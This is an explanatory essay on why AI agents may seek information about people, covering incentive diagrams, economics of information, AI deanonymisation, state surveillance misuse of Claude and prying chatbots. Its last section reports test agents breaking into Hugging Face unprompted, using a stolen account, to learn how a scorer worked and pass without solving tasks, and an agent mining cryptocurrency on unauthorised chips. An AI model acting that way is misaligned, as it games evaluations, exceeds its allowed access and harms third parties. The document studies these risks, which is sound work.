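An agent has a reason to learn something if knowing it could lead to a better decision. Acting on that reason conflicts with people's interests if they have the information and would object to how the agent gets it, or if they lose when the agent uses it. Computer scientists can use diagrams of such situations to show which facts might be worth knowing, even without numbers. The diagrams also distinguish an agent's reason to know something about a person from a reason to change that person.

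### Diagrams of what an agent sees and affects

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which consist of points joined by arrows. Each point is a decision the agent makes, a payoff it tries to maximise, or some other fact about the world. An arrow means that the first point directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent sees that fact before it decides.

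The choice between two boxes, one of which holds 100, can be drawn as a simple diagram. The location of the money and the agent's choice each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow runs from the location to the choice, because the agent can't see where the money is. The value of seeing it is how much adding that arrow would improve the best payoff the agent can get on average.

Usually nobody knows the numbers, so Everitt and colleagues prove that a test can rely on the arrows alone. After adding an arrow from a fact X to the decision, one checks whether this holds:

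X ⊥ U | D, O

D is the decision, O is everything else the agent sees beforehand, and U is the payoffs that the decision can affect. The formula means that once D and O are known, X reveals nothing more about U. If it holds, the agent has no reason to look at X, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If it doesn't hold, X is valuable for some probabilities and payoffs but perhaps not for the real ones, so the test can't prove that the agent has a reason to look.

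One example is a program that predicts how well applicants will do at university. In the diagram, race affects which high school people attend, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. If the program is given an applicant's school, also knowing their race doesn't improve its prediction, because race affects grades only through the school. If the designers withhold the school, race becomes useful for guessing it. Denying an agent one source of information can therefore give it a reason to look for a more sensitive one. Conversely, an agent with good public information may have nothing to gain from private records.

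Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and that drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships. Their test covers a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to agents that make several decisions and remember enough from one to the next. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves only part of what a complete test would require for agents that forget important observations.

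### Knowing people's opinions and changing them

A system that recommends posts to a user can have both kinds of incentive. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions shape the user's later opinions. The posts and the later opinions determine how often the user clicks, which is the system's payoff.

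The system may have a reason to know the original opinions, because the model could be wrong about them and the truth would help it predict clicks. But it can't control them, since nothing it shows now can change what the user thought before. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its payoff. Such a chain runs from the posts through the later opinions to the clicks. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

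Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. By the value-of-information test, it could also lose its reason to find out more about the user, because its payoff would depend only on the posts and on a model it can already see. Somebody would still have to collect the data for that model, and the designers would have to decide how.

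Removing an agent's reason to control people doesn't always remove its reason to learn about them. *MONA* (2025) uses the same control test to analyse a training method that rewards each step partly based on an overseer's approval. It proves that the agent has no incentive to control what happens in later steps. But the agent could still benefit from knowing what the overseer is likely to approve.

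The diagrams can also include an agent's decision to look for information. In the two-box problem, a decision about where to look affects what the agent sees, which affects its choice of box and therefore its payoff. If looking means opening someone's private file, another arrow runs from that decision to the owner's loss of privacy. No arrow leads from that loss to the agent's payoff, so the agent has no reason to cause the loss for its own sake or to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues note that side effects like this one don't count as control incentives, even if every optimal plan has them.

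### Where the useful information is

Anyone can get some information by studying nature. An agent looking for a better battery material can learn a lot from experiments, and one that proves theorems may need only computation. Other information is in public records. But an agent that negotiates, sells things or works for someone often needs to know what particular people want or plan to do, and those people may be the only ones who know.

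A more capable agent may need to know about more things. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that continue to do well when parts of their surroundings change. Under certain conditions, such an agent's behaviour is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects its payoff. If people affect the payoff, the model has to include them. The theorem doesn't cover how the agent learned about people, and much of that information could come from published sources.

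Secrecy can make information more valuable to the agent that takes it. In *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) study an auction in which one bidder knows more than another about what the item is worth. If the less-informed bidder can observe some of what the other knows, it prefers to do so covertly, because a rival that knew about the leak could change its bid. This gives an agent a reason not to ask for information, even if the owner would have provided it.

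### Three ways to find the right box

Suppose an agent can try one way of finding the money before it chooses between the two boxes, where perfect information is worth 50.

- It can ask someone who may know, which costs 5 and produces the answer 60% of the time.
- It can search public records, which costs 10 and works 80% of the time.
- It can break into a private file, which costs 2 and always works, but does 200 points of harm to other people.

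If a method fails, the agent guesses. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 25, searching is worth 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30, and breaking in is worth 50 − 2 = 48.

| Method | Net gain to the agent | Harm to others | Value if harm has a weight of 0.1 | Value if harm has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Public search | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Intrusion | 48 | 200 | 28 | −152 |

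An agent that doesn't care about the harm breaks in, because intrusion is worth 48 points to it and searching the public records is worth 30. If the agent instead gives each point of harm a weight w, compared with a point of its own gain, intrusion is worth 48 − 200w. This is less than 30 when w is above 0.09, so even an agent that cares a tenth as much about other people's losses as about its own gains would search the public records.

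This encouraging result depends on the agent having only one try. Suppose it can use another method when one fails, and the methods fail independently. An agent with a weight of 0.1 would ask first and then search. In 8% of cases both would fail, and the agent would have to guess or break in. Since intrusion is worth 28 more to it than guessing, it would break in, perhaps to the file of the person who had refused to answer. Only a weight above 0.24 would rule out intrusion.

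Higher stakes also weaken the protection. If the box held 10,000 and everything else stayed the same, a public search would be worth 3,990 and intrusion 4,998. An agent with one try would then break in even if it counted the harm fully, at a weight of 1. The agent would gain more than other people lost, so someone who cares only about the total might approve, but the owner of the file would still lose and never agreed to it. A rule that forbade intrusion regardless of the benefit would protect the owner as long as the agent followed it.

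The example assumes that no such rule exists and that nobody can catch the agent. A penalty could deter even an agent that cared nothing about the harm. With one try and the original prize, intrusion is worth 18 more to the agent than a search, so a 10% chance of detection would deter it if the penalty were above 180. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be above 1,800. Penalties therefore deter agents less as they get better at avoiding detection.

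The file might also contain a false answer. *Strategic Leaks in First-Price Auctions and Tacit Collusion* considers a bidder who uses a spy to learn a rival's bid, but the spy may secretly work for the rival and report distorted information. In the box example, an agent that trusts a false answer wins nothing instead of 100. If the agent always trusted the file, an 18% chance of a false answer would make intrusion no better than searching.

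All these numbers are invented, and the harm of 200 would be especially hard to measure in a real case. The example shows that intrusion is attractive when it is easy and reliable compared with the alternatives. Better public records would make it less attractive, and so would making it easier to ask people.

### When an agent learns in order to help

Asking works best when the person who answers benefits from what the agent does next. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this as what is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, even without a separate goal of asking questions, and the person benefits from teaching it.

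In one of their examples, a robot helps a person who wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. If the person makes two paperclips, they are worth 1.04, but the robot might conclude that the person strongly prefers them and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If the person makes one of each and the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 at the start, but the information makes the robot's output worth 3.2 more.

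Van Merwijk and colleagues use their test to confirm that the person's actions can give the robot useful information. In this case, learning about someone is in that person's interest. If a question annoys the person, the robot's payoff falls too, so it has a reason to ask only questions that are worth the annoyance.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this idea into a language-model assistant. Before it acts, the assistant estimates how much an answer would improve the result and subtracts the burden the question would place on the user. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the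 assistant asked fewer questions and relied on their corrections. The users were themselves language models, so real people might respond differently.

Ordinary reasoning models in the same study generally asked fewer questions when they had more computation for thinking. They seemed to use it to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also found that assistants tended not to ask clarifying questions. The average score was 24.2%, although the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. *AssistanceZero* (2025) attributes the lack of questions partly to training that rewards single replies according to human ratings, which discourages models from asking or expressing doubt. These assistants have therefore often gathered too little information from their own users.

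Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even an assistant that shares a person's goals may sometimes have to hide information from them to serve them best. One reason is to discover what the person wants. For example, an assistant could hide the prices of two holidays to see which one a traveller would choose if price didn't matter. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can tell it what they want. Another reason is that the person may make more mistakes when they have all the information. Hiding information for either reason serves the person's goals, but many people would still object to an assistant deciding what they may see.

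The model is also less reassuring when it involves more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) considers a robot that serves several people who want different things. They may mislead it about their preferences to get more of what they want, which makes asking less reliable. People whom the assistant doesn't serve have even less protection. An assistant that is helping someone win an auction would benefit from reading a rival's private valuation, and the rival's loss matters to it only if its user cares about the rival.

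### When learning pays only the learner

Even information that an agent obtains without intruding on anyone can make other people worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this with an example about corn in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which distinguishes discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a metal. Foreknowledge is early news of something that everyone will find out anyway, such as next year's weather.

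In the example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year has a 60% chance of being good, in which case each person will have 200 units. If it is bad, each will have 80. People can trade promises of corn that are valid only if the year is good or only if it is bad. Since everyone is alike, they have no reason to trade at first. No one wants to trade when the price of a one-unit promise is 0.3 units of present corn for a good year and 0.5 for a bad year.

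A person who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell the 80 units promised for a bad year, which they now know are worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and use that corn to buy another 133 units for a good year. On Hirshleifer's scale of wellbeing, the chance to learn either kind of news in secret raises the person's expected score from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone got the same news, prices would change immediately and nobody would buy the worthless promises. Everyone would keep the corn they were going to have anyway, and their expected score would stay at 9.54. The secret news creates no corn, so the informed person's gain comes entirely from other people.

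This is a problem for the harmlessness claim, which assumes that one agent's knowledge leaves everyone else with as much as before. An agent can share knowledge and still have it, but it loses the advantage of being the only one who does. *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (2025) gives a modern example. A trader who can act milliseconds after another may see new prices on other exchanges in between and profit at the first trader's expense. An AI better than people at forecasting prices could do the same on a larger scale without reading anyone's private files.

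Foreknowledge can benefit everyone if it changes what people produce. Suppose that each person in Hirshleifer's example can also invest one unit of corn now, and must choose between getting 25 more units if the year is good and 24 more if it is bad. If everyone knows that the year will be good, they all choose the 25 units and there is more corn. But someone who knows it secretly has a reason to choose the 24 units for a bad year, because they sell for 12 units of present corn, while the 25 sell for only 7.5. That person's investment then produces no corn, because the year is good, and the loss falls on the buyers, who didn't know it would be.

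The hope of such profits can also lead people to spend too much on gathering information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each sure of their own horse might pay for it together. Similarly, competing AI systems could use a lot of computing power trying to be the first to learn news that would soon be public.

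Discovery is more likely to benefit other people, because without it they might never have the knowledge. Economists usually worry that inventors do too little research, since others can copy the results without paying. Hirshleifer pointed out that inventors can also profit from knowing about an invention first. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, mostly without success, but he could have bought land suitable for growing cotton before its price rose. The sellers would have lost that increase, but everyone who used the gin would still have benefited. Hirshleifer found no general rule for whether such profits would lead to too much research or still leave too little.

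## Can learning about people become surveillance or manipulation?

An agent that has a reason to find out private information about people can deduce it from what they have published, record them continuously, or get them to talk. By 2026, AI systems could do all three cheaply, and companies and governments were using them for some of this. In nearly all known cases, people told the systems to do it. There is therefore strong evidence about what AI systems can learn about people, but much weaker evidence about whether they would try to learn it without being told to.

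### Why copying a private fact can harm someone

Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor's receptionist tells the patient's employer. The patient knows as much as before but may lose a promotion because the employer now knows too. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why this violates the patient's privacy. Every flow of information has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information, and terms on which the sender passes it on. Each social setting has its own norms about these, and a flow that breaks them violates someone's privacy. The doctor was entitled to know about the illness, in confidence, but the employer wasn't.

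The theory doesn't divide facts into public and private. A woman's neighbours and letter carrier know her address, and she may not mind. But if she has left a violent husband, it is dangerous for him to know it. The harm depends on who else has the information, while the claim that gathering it is harmless is based only on how much the owner has left.

Norms can also be unsettled or bad. For instance, a custom of keeping salaries secret may help employers more than workers. Nissenbaum therefore treats a break with existing norms as a reason for suspicion, but one that the benefits of the new flow of information can outweigh.

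A harder case for the theory is a machine that works out what illness someone has, tells nobody and never acts on it. The person can no longer decide who knows, but nothing else in their life has changed. This is at most a minor conflict of interests, but it becomes serious if the machine stores the information where others can find it or uses it against the person.

### Working out private facts from public text

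*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of how well language models infer personal facts. It used 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, labelled by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. The best of the nine models tested inferred about 85% of the attributes correctly from the comments on its first guess, and 95% within three. In one example, a user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

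The labels came from careful human readers, who could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. So the 85% measures how often the models agreed with those readers, not how often they were right about the users. The models had neither aid, but they worked about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. At that speed, the 112 hours of labelling would take about half an hour. Removing personal details with commercial anonymisation software didn't prevent the inferences, because the models also used slang and context that the software left in.

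Facts that are harmless individually can identify someone in combination. The shares in this example are invented, and it assumes that the facts are independent of each other:

| Fact inferred | Share of people it fits | Americans who fit all facts so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 340 million |
| Lives in a particular city | 1 in 100 | 3.4 million |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.7 million |
| Was born in a particular year | 1 in 80 | 21,000 |
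| Has a particular job | 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 20 | 1 |

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people by name from their anonymised forum posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that the agent used the same clues as a skilled investigator would. Most people used to be protected because nobody would pay an investigator to spend hours on them.

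People who link to their own LinkedIn page probably don't try hard to stay anonymous, so the agent would identify fewer people who do try. Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker needn't make more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles. But if the agent still made 25 wrong guesses and only 25 right ones, half the people it named would have no connection to the account, and some of them could be blamed for things they never wrote.

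The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It seems to have named nine people correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22.

The newest models can sometimes identify an anonymous writer without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, working from a single text without web access, correctly named who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews. Researchers wrote the reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, which never made them public. The model also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, those with more than 500 posts in the past year. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, so someone who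 has published little is much harder to identify this way.

Accuracy also depended on how much reasoning the model did. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally infer personal attributes more accurately, though this doesn't always hold across model families. For example, Gemma-4-12B did better than the larger Qwen3-14B. These results suggest that an agent that improves itself can learn more about people without collecting anything new about them. A comment from which software could infer nothing about its author in 2015 may now identify that person, who can't take back the copies.

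### Recording people continuously

AI agents that operate computers need examples of how people move between windows, correct mistakes and choose from menus. Public text contains few such examples, so companies have begun to record them. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of its American employees. The sites where the program records them include Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

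Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reports Meta's position that the recordings are used only to train models, that safeguards protect sensitive content, and that managers can't see the data. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees' keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* quotes an internal memo that told employees they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work". Meta was also preparing to lay off about 10% of its staff, and some employees suspected that they were training their replacements.

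When an employee asked about opting out of the recording, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that this wasn't possible on a work laptop (Token Runner, *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*, 2026). More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Later that month, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the programme while it looked into security concerns. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

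Meta recorded its staff to make AI more capable, not to watch them. If Meta's account is right, no manager misused anything, yet many employees still objected, partly to the recording itself and partly to what the resulting models would do to their jobs. A promise about how recordings will be used also gives limited protection, because a recording made to teach a model about menus may contain a password or a message from a doctor, and whoever obtains it can use it for something else.

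Governments have used AI for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found on its own service and shut down between January and July. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. At the consultant's request, the system can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant.

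An office in China that collects intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, it produced thousands of investigations a month. Its dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures had a standard heading for anything the state could use as leverage against the person. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

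Anthropic says these cases are the most notable, not typical, and it can see only what happens on its own service, so they don't show how common AI surveillance is. However, they show that the shortage of analysts and engineers, which used to limit how many people a state could watch, is disappearing.

### Getting people to talk

A chatbot can also collect personal information by asking for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. The first kind was an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to collect personal information. The second asked for it at every turn, and the third answered the user's question before asking. The fourth also offered sympathy, told short stories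 about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

All three kinds of prying chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary one, which collected almost none. More than 90% of the people who talked to the prying chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of people who saw a form offering a more personalised chat in return for personal details. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

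The sympathetic chatbot collected less information than the other two prying ones, but people didn't notice what it was doing. They trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot, whereas they thought the direct one asked for too much. They were also more honest with it. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false answers by checking participants' records or spotting obvious fakes. Of these, 33 involved the direct chatbot or the one that answered questions first, and four involved the sympathetic one. An agent designed to collect accurate information would therefore have an incentive to seem kind.

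The models are small by current standards, and the largest extracted the most. But the participants were paid volunteers in a university study, who may have felt safer than they would with an unknown company. The trial also counted facts without measuring how much harm each could do, and some facts, such as a person's age, are rarely secret.

A chatbot can obtain personal information without asking for it directly. Staab and colleagues simulated chatbots with a public task, such as conversation, and a hidden task of steering users towards harmless-sounding remarks that reveal where they live or how old they are. A question about the drive to work could lead someone to mention the hook turn. People can refuse to give their address, but it is hard to refuse every question whose answer might help someone guess it.

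### From knowing people to influencing them

Learning about people could also make it easier to change what they think or do. The two most informative recent studies measure persuasion and donations, not how well an AI extracts secrets. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

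*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

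The AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from knowing the listener. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a person's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailoring messages to the individual was much more persuasive than using one generic message. If knowing the listener doesn't help much, an agent that wants to win arguments gains little from prying into people's lives.

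But the volume of claims blurs Simon's distinction, because reasons are open to inspection only if people can tell which of them are true. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

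Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a long political argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't appeared in the real world.

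These results are reassuring about political opinions, but knowledge of a particular person can be used for things other than argument, such as impersonation. Anthropic describes an operation that it linked to an Iranian opposition group, in which Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. The operators then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. They also analysed almost 52,000 messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

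Information about people can also be used to pressure them. An operator whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used Claude to look for potential informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. Claude helped to profile people who were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families, and the operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. A threat to someone's relatives can work without changing that person's opinions, but the agent has to know the person's circumstances. Studies of persuasion don't measure this kind of pressure, so the small long-term effects they find are little evidence of how well it works.

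### How much an agent can learn without the harm

Much useful learning about people doesn't require any of this. An agent that wants to know how people use menus doesn't need to know which person clicked, and one that wants to know how common an illness is doesn't need anybody's medical record. Statisticians have had a method for such cases since the 1960s, called randomized response. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. They answer truthfully if it lands heads and say yes if it lands tails. If p is the share of people for whom the true answer is yes, then:

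share who say yes = 0.5 + 0.5p

If 60% say yes, p is 20%. The researcher learns this without learning which people the fact is true of, although a yes raises the chance that it is true of the person who said it from 20% to 33%.

A phone or laptop can do something similar automatically by analysing its owner's data locally and sending out only a summary or a deliberately blurred answer. Whether this protects anyone depends on who controls the machine. Lakana 360 also ran models on its operator's own hardware, so the data stayed with the intelligence service that people needed protection from, and Anthropic couldn't switch the system off by banning the consultant's account.

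Data minimization, collecting only what a task needs, also reduces the risk of identification. In the table above, omitting the person's job would leave about 1,000 candidates instead of one. Meta could have recorded clicks on menus without recording every keystroke. But some tasks need a revealing fact. In a test from *InferPriv* (2026), an assistant drafts a reply using what it remembers about its user, and a second model tries to guess the user's private attributes from the reply alone. In one condition, the assistant has instructions to include only necessary details. Even a reply that follows them perfectly may have to ask for a meal with less salt, which suggests a health problem.

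Consent answers the objection most directly, because people who agree to a flow of information set its terms. A company could pay volunteers to record their screens, and many would accept. Consent works less well when refusing could have serious consequences. TechTarget notes that European law rarely treats an employee's consent as freely given, and an American expert it quotes thinks Europe wouldn't allow Meta's programme. Consent also can't easily cover inference, because someone who posts on a forum agrees that people may read the post but can't foresee what a later model will infer from it. A volunteer also can't consent for a colleague whose messages appear on the screen.

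These methods work best when an agent is learning about people in general. They help less when it is trying to learn something about one person, such as the lowest price a particular seller would accept, because it then needs the private fact itself. The only harmless way to get that fact may be to ask and accept a refusal.

### What people ordered and what the systems did unasked

A defender of the harmlessness claim can object that these are all cases of human misconduct. A consultant designed the Malian system, Meta decided to record its staff, and researchers told the chatbots to pry. On this view, the cases reflect what people want to know about each other rather than what an AI would want to know.

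The evidence largely supports this objection, since the systems in these cases applied their skills to aims that people had chosen. Zhan and colleagues found that in 85% of conversations with the ordinary chatbots, the chatbot rarely asked for personal data. The models declined even when the researchers told them plainly to ask for it, so the researchers had to give them a role such as detective. In Anthropic's cases, Claude refused some of the worst requests, including covert interrogation, and its failures consisted of helping with requests it should have refused. For example, it turned down a request for a report on people whom Chinese security officials considered troublesome, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to bring under control. It also wrote surveillance software for Iranian units whose explicit requests for profiling it had refused.

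Orders and initiative are harder to tell apart when a person orders only a result. Lermen and colleagues told their agent to identify someone, and the agent chose what to search for, which candidates to consider and what would confirm a match. Choosing such steps is pursuing instrumental subgoals, but the order itself was to invade someone's privacy. Better evidence of initiative would be an agent with an unrelated task, such as selling a house, that looked into a buyer's divorce because this helped it negotiate. None of these studies tested that.

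Ordinary assistants may also accumulate private facts without anyone intending it, because most useful assistants have a reason to take notes about their users. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in assistants that remember past conversations. Every five sessions, it tracks the build-up by giving a model all the assistant's notes about a user and asking the model to infer 24 attributes, such as age, sex and location.

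Today's chatbots show little sign of wanting private information for purposes of their own, but this is only limited reassurance, because most of them would gain nothing from it. Companies have trained them mainly to give good replies, and their task usually ends with the conversation. An agent with a long-term goal that depends on particular people would gain from knowing private things about them, for the reasons given in the formal models of incentives. It could deduce much of this from public posts. Working out a name that way costs a few dollars, and the person concerned will never see it happen, whereas stealing a file leaves traces that someone might detect and punish. Prevention would therefore depend mostly on the agent's refusals and its aversion to harming people. Cases in which agents broke into computers without orders show more clearly whether agents keep to such limits when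 information would help them.

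## What have AI agents done to get information or computing power they were not given?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to, and most of them were trying to find out how the test scored them. Models from Anthropic also broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and an agent in training on Alibaba's cloud used the chips there without permission to mine cryptocurrency. It is harder to establish why the agents did these things, because most of them were doing hacking exercises, many of which had no proper solution.

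### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and tried to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

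METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left other agents a message in a system they all used to install software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small percentage took part.

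Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, and each could produce the correct flag without solving its task. They didn't just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the flag alone would have earned a pass.

This mistake made information about the scorer very valuable to the agents. An agent that knew the truth would have submitted its flag at once instead of perhaps spending days trying to make its answer look legitimate. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

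They tried milder methods first. On 10 July, agents requested access to private datasets, and a few of these requests succeeded. Other agents got no reply, or wanted datasets that nobody could request. One agent made its request from a stolen account, which it chose because the account looked well established. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files they weren't supposed to reveal, and within hours hundreds of agents had joined the attack. The agent in the two-box example follows roughly the same order, asking and searching before it breaks in.

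OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They don't seem to have learned anything useful about the scorer. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What the agents were looking for

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way. Most were too long for a person to read in the time available, so the team had other AI agents search and summarise them. They used these agents to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Most had several:

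| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer in about 60 of them, and solutions or records in about 30. METR adds that these two reasons are hard to tell apart, since an agent could look for records of other attempts in order to study the scorer.

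In its first public account, OpenAI reported that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and had looked for secret information that would let them cheat. But METR found that many of these agents had a way to produce the flag and were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They were missing a fact about how OpenAI would judge them.

Information was therefore a step towards a passing score, not something the agents wanted for its own sake. The 44 that were exploring come closest to curiosity, but METR describes their motive as a broad hope of finding something to share with the others. One agent that coordinated much of the work on tricking the scorer had other agents look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test programs. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, as one would expect of an agent that wanted information only as a means. (Its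 transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

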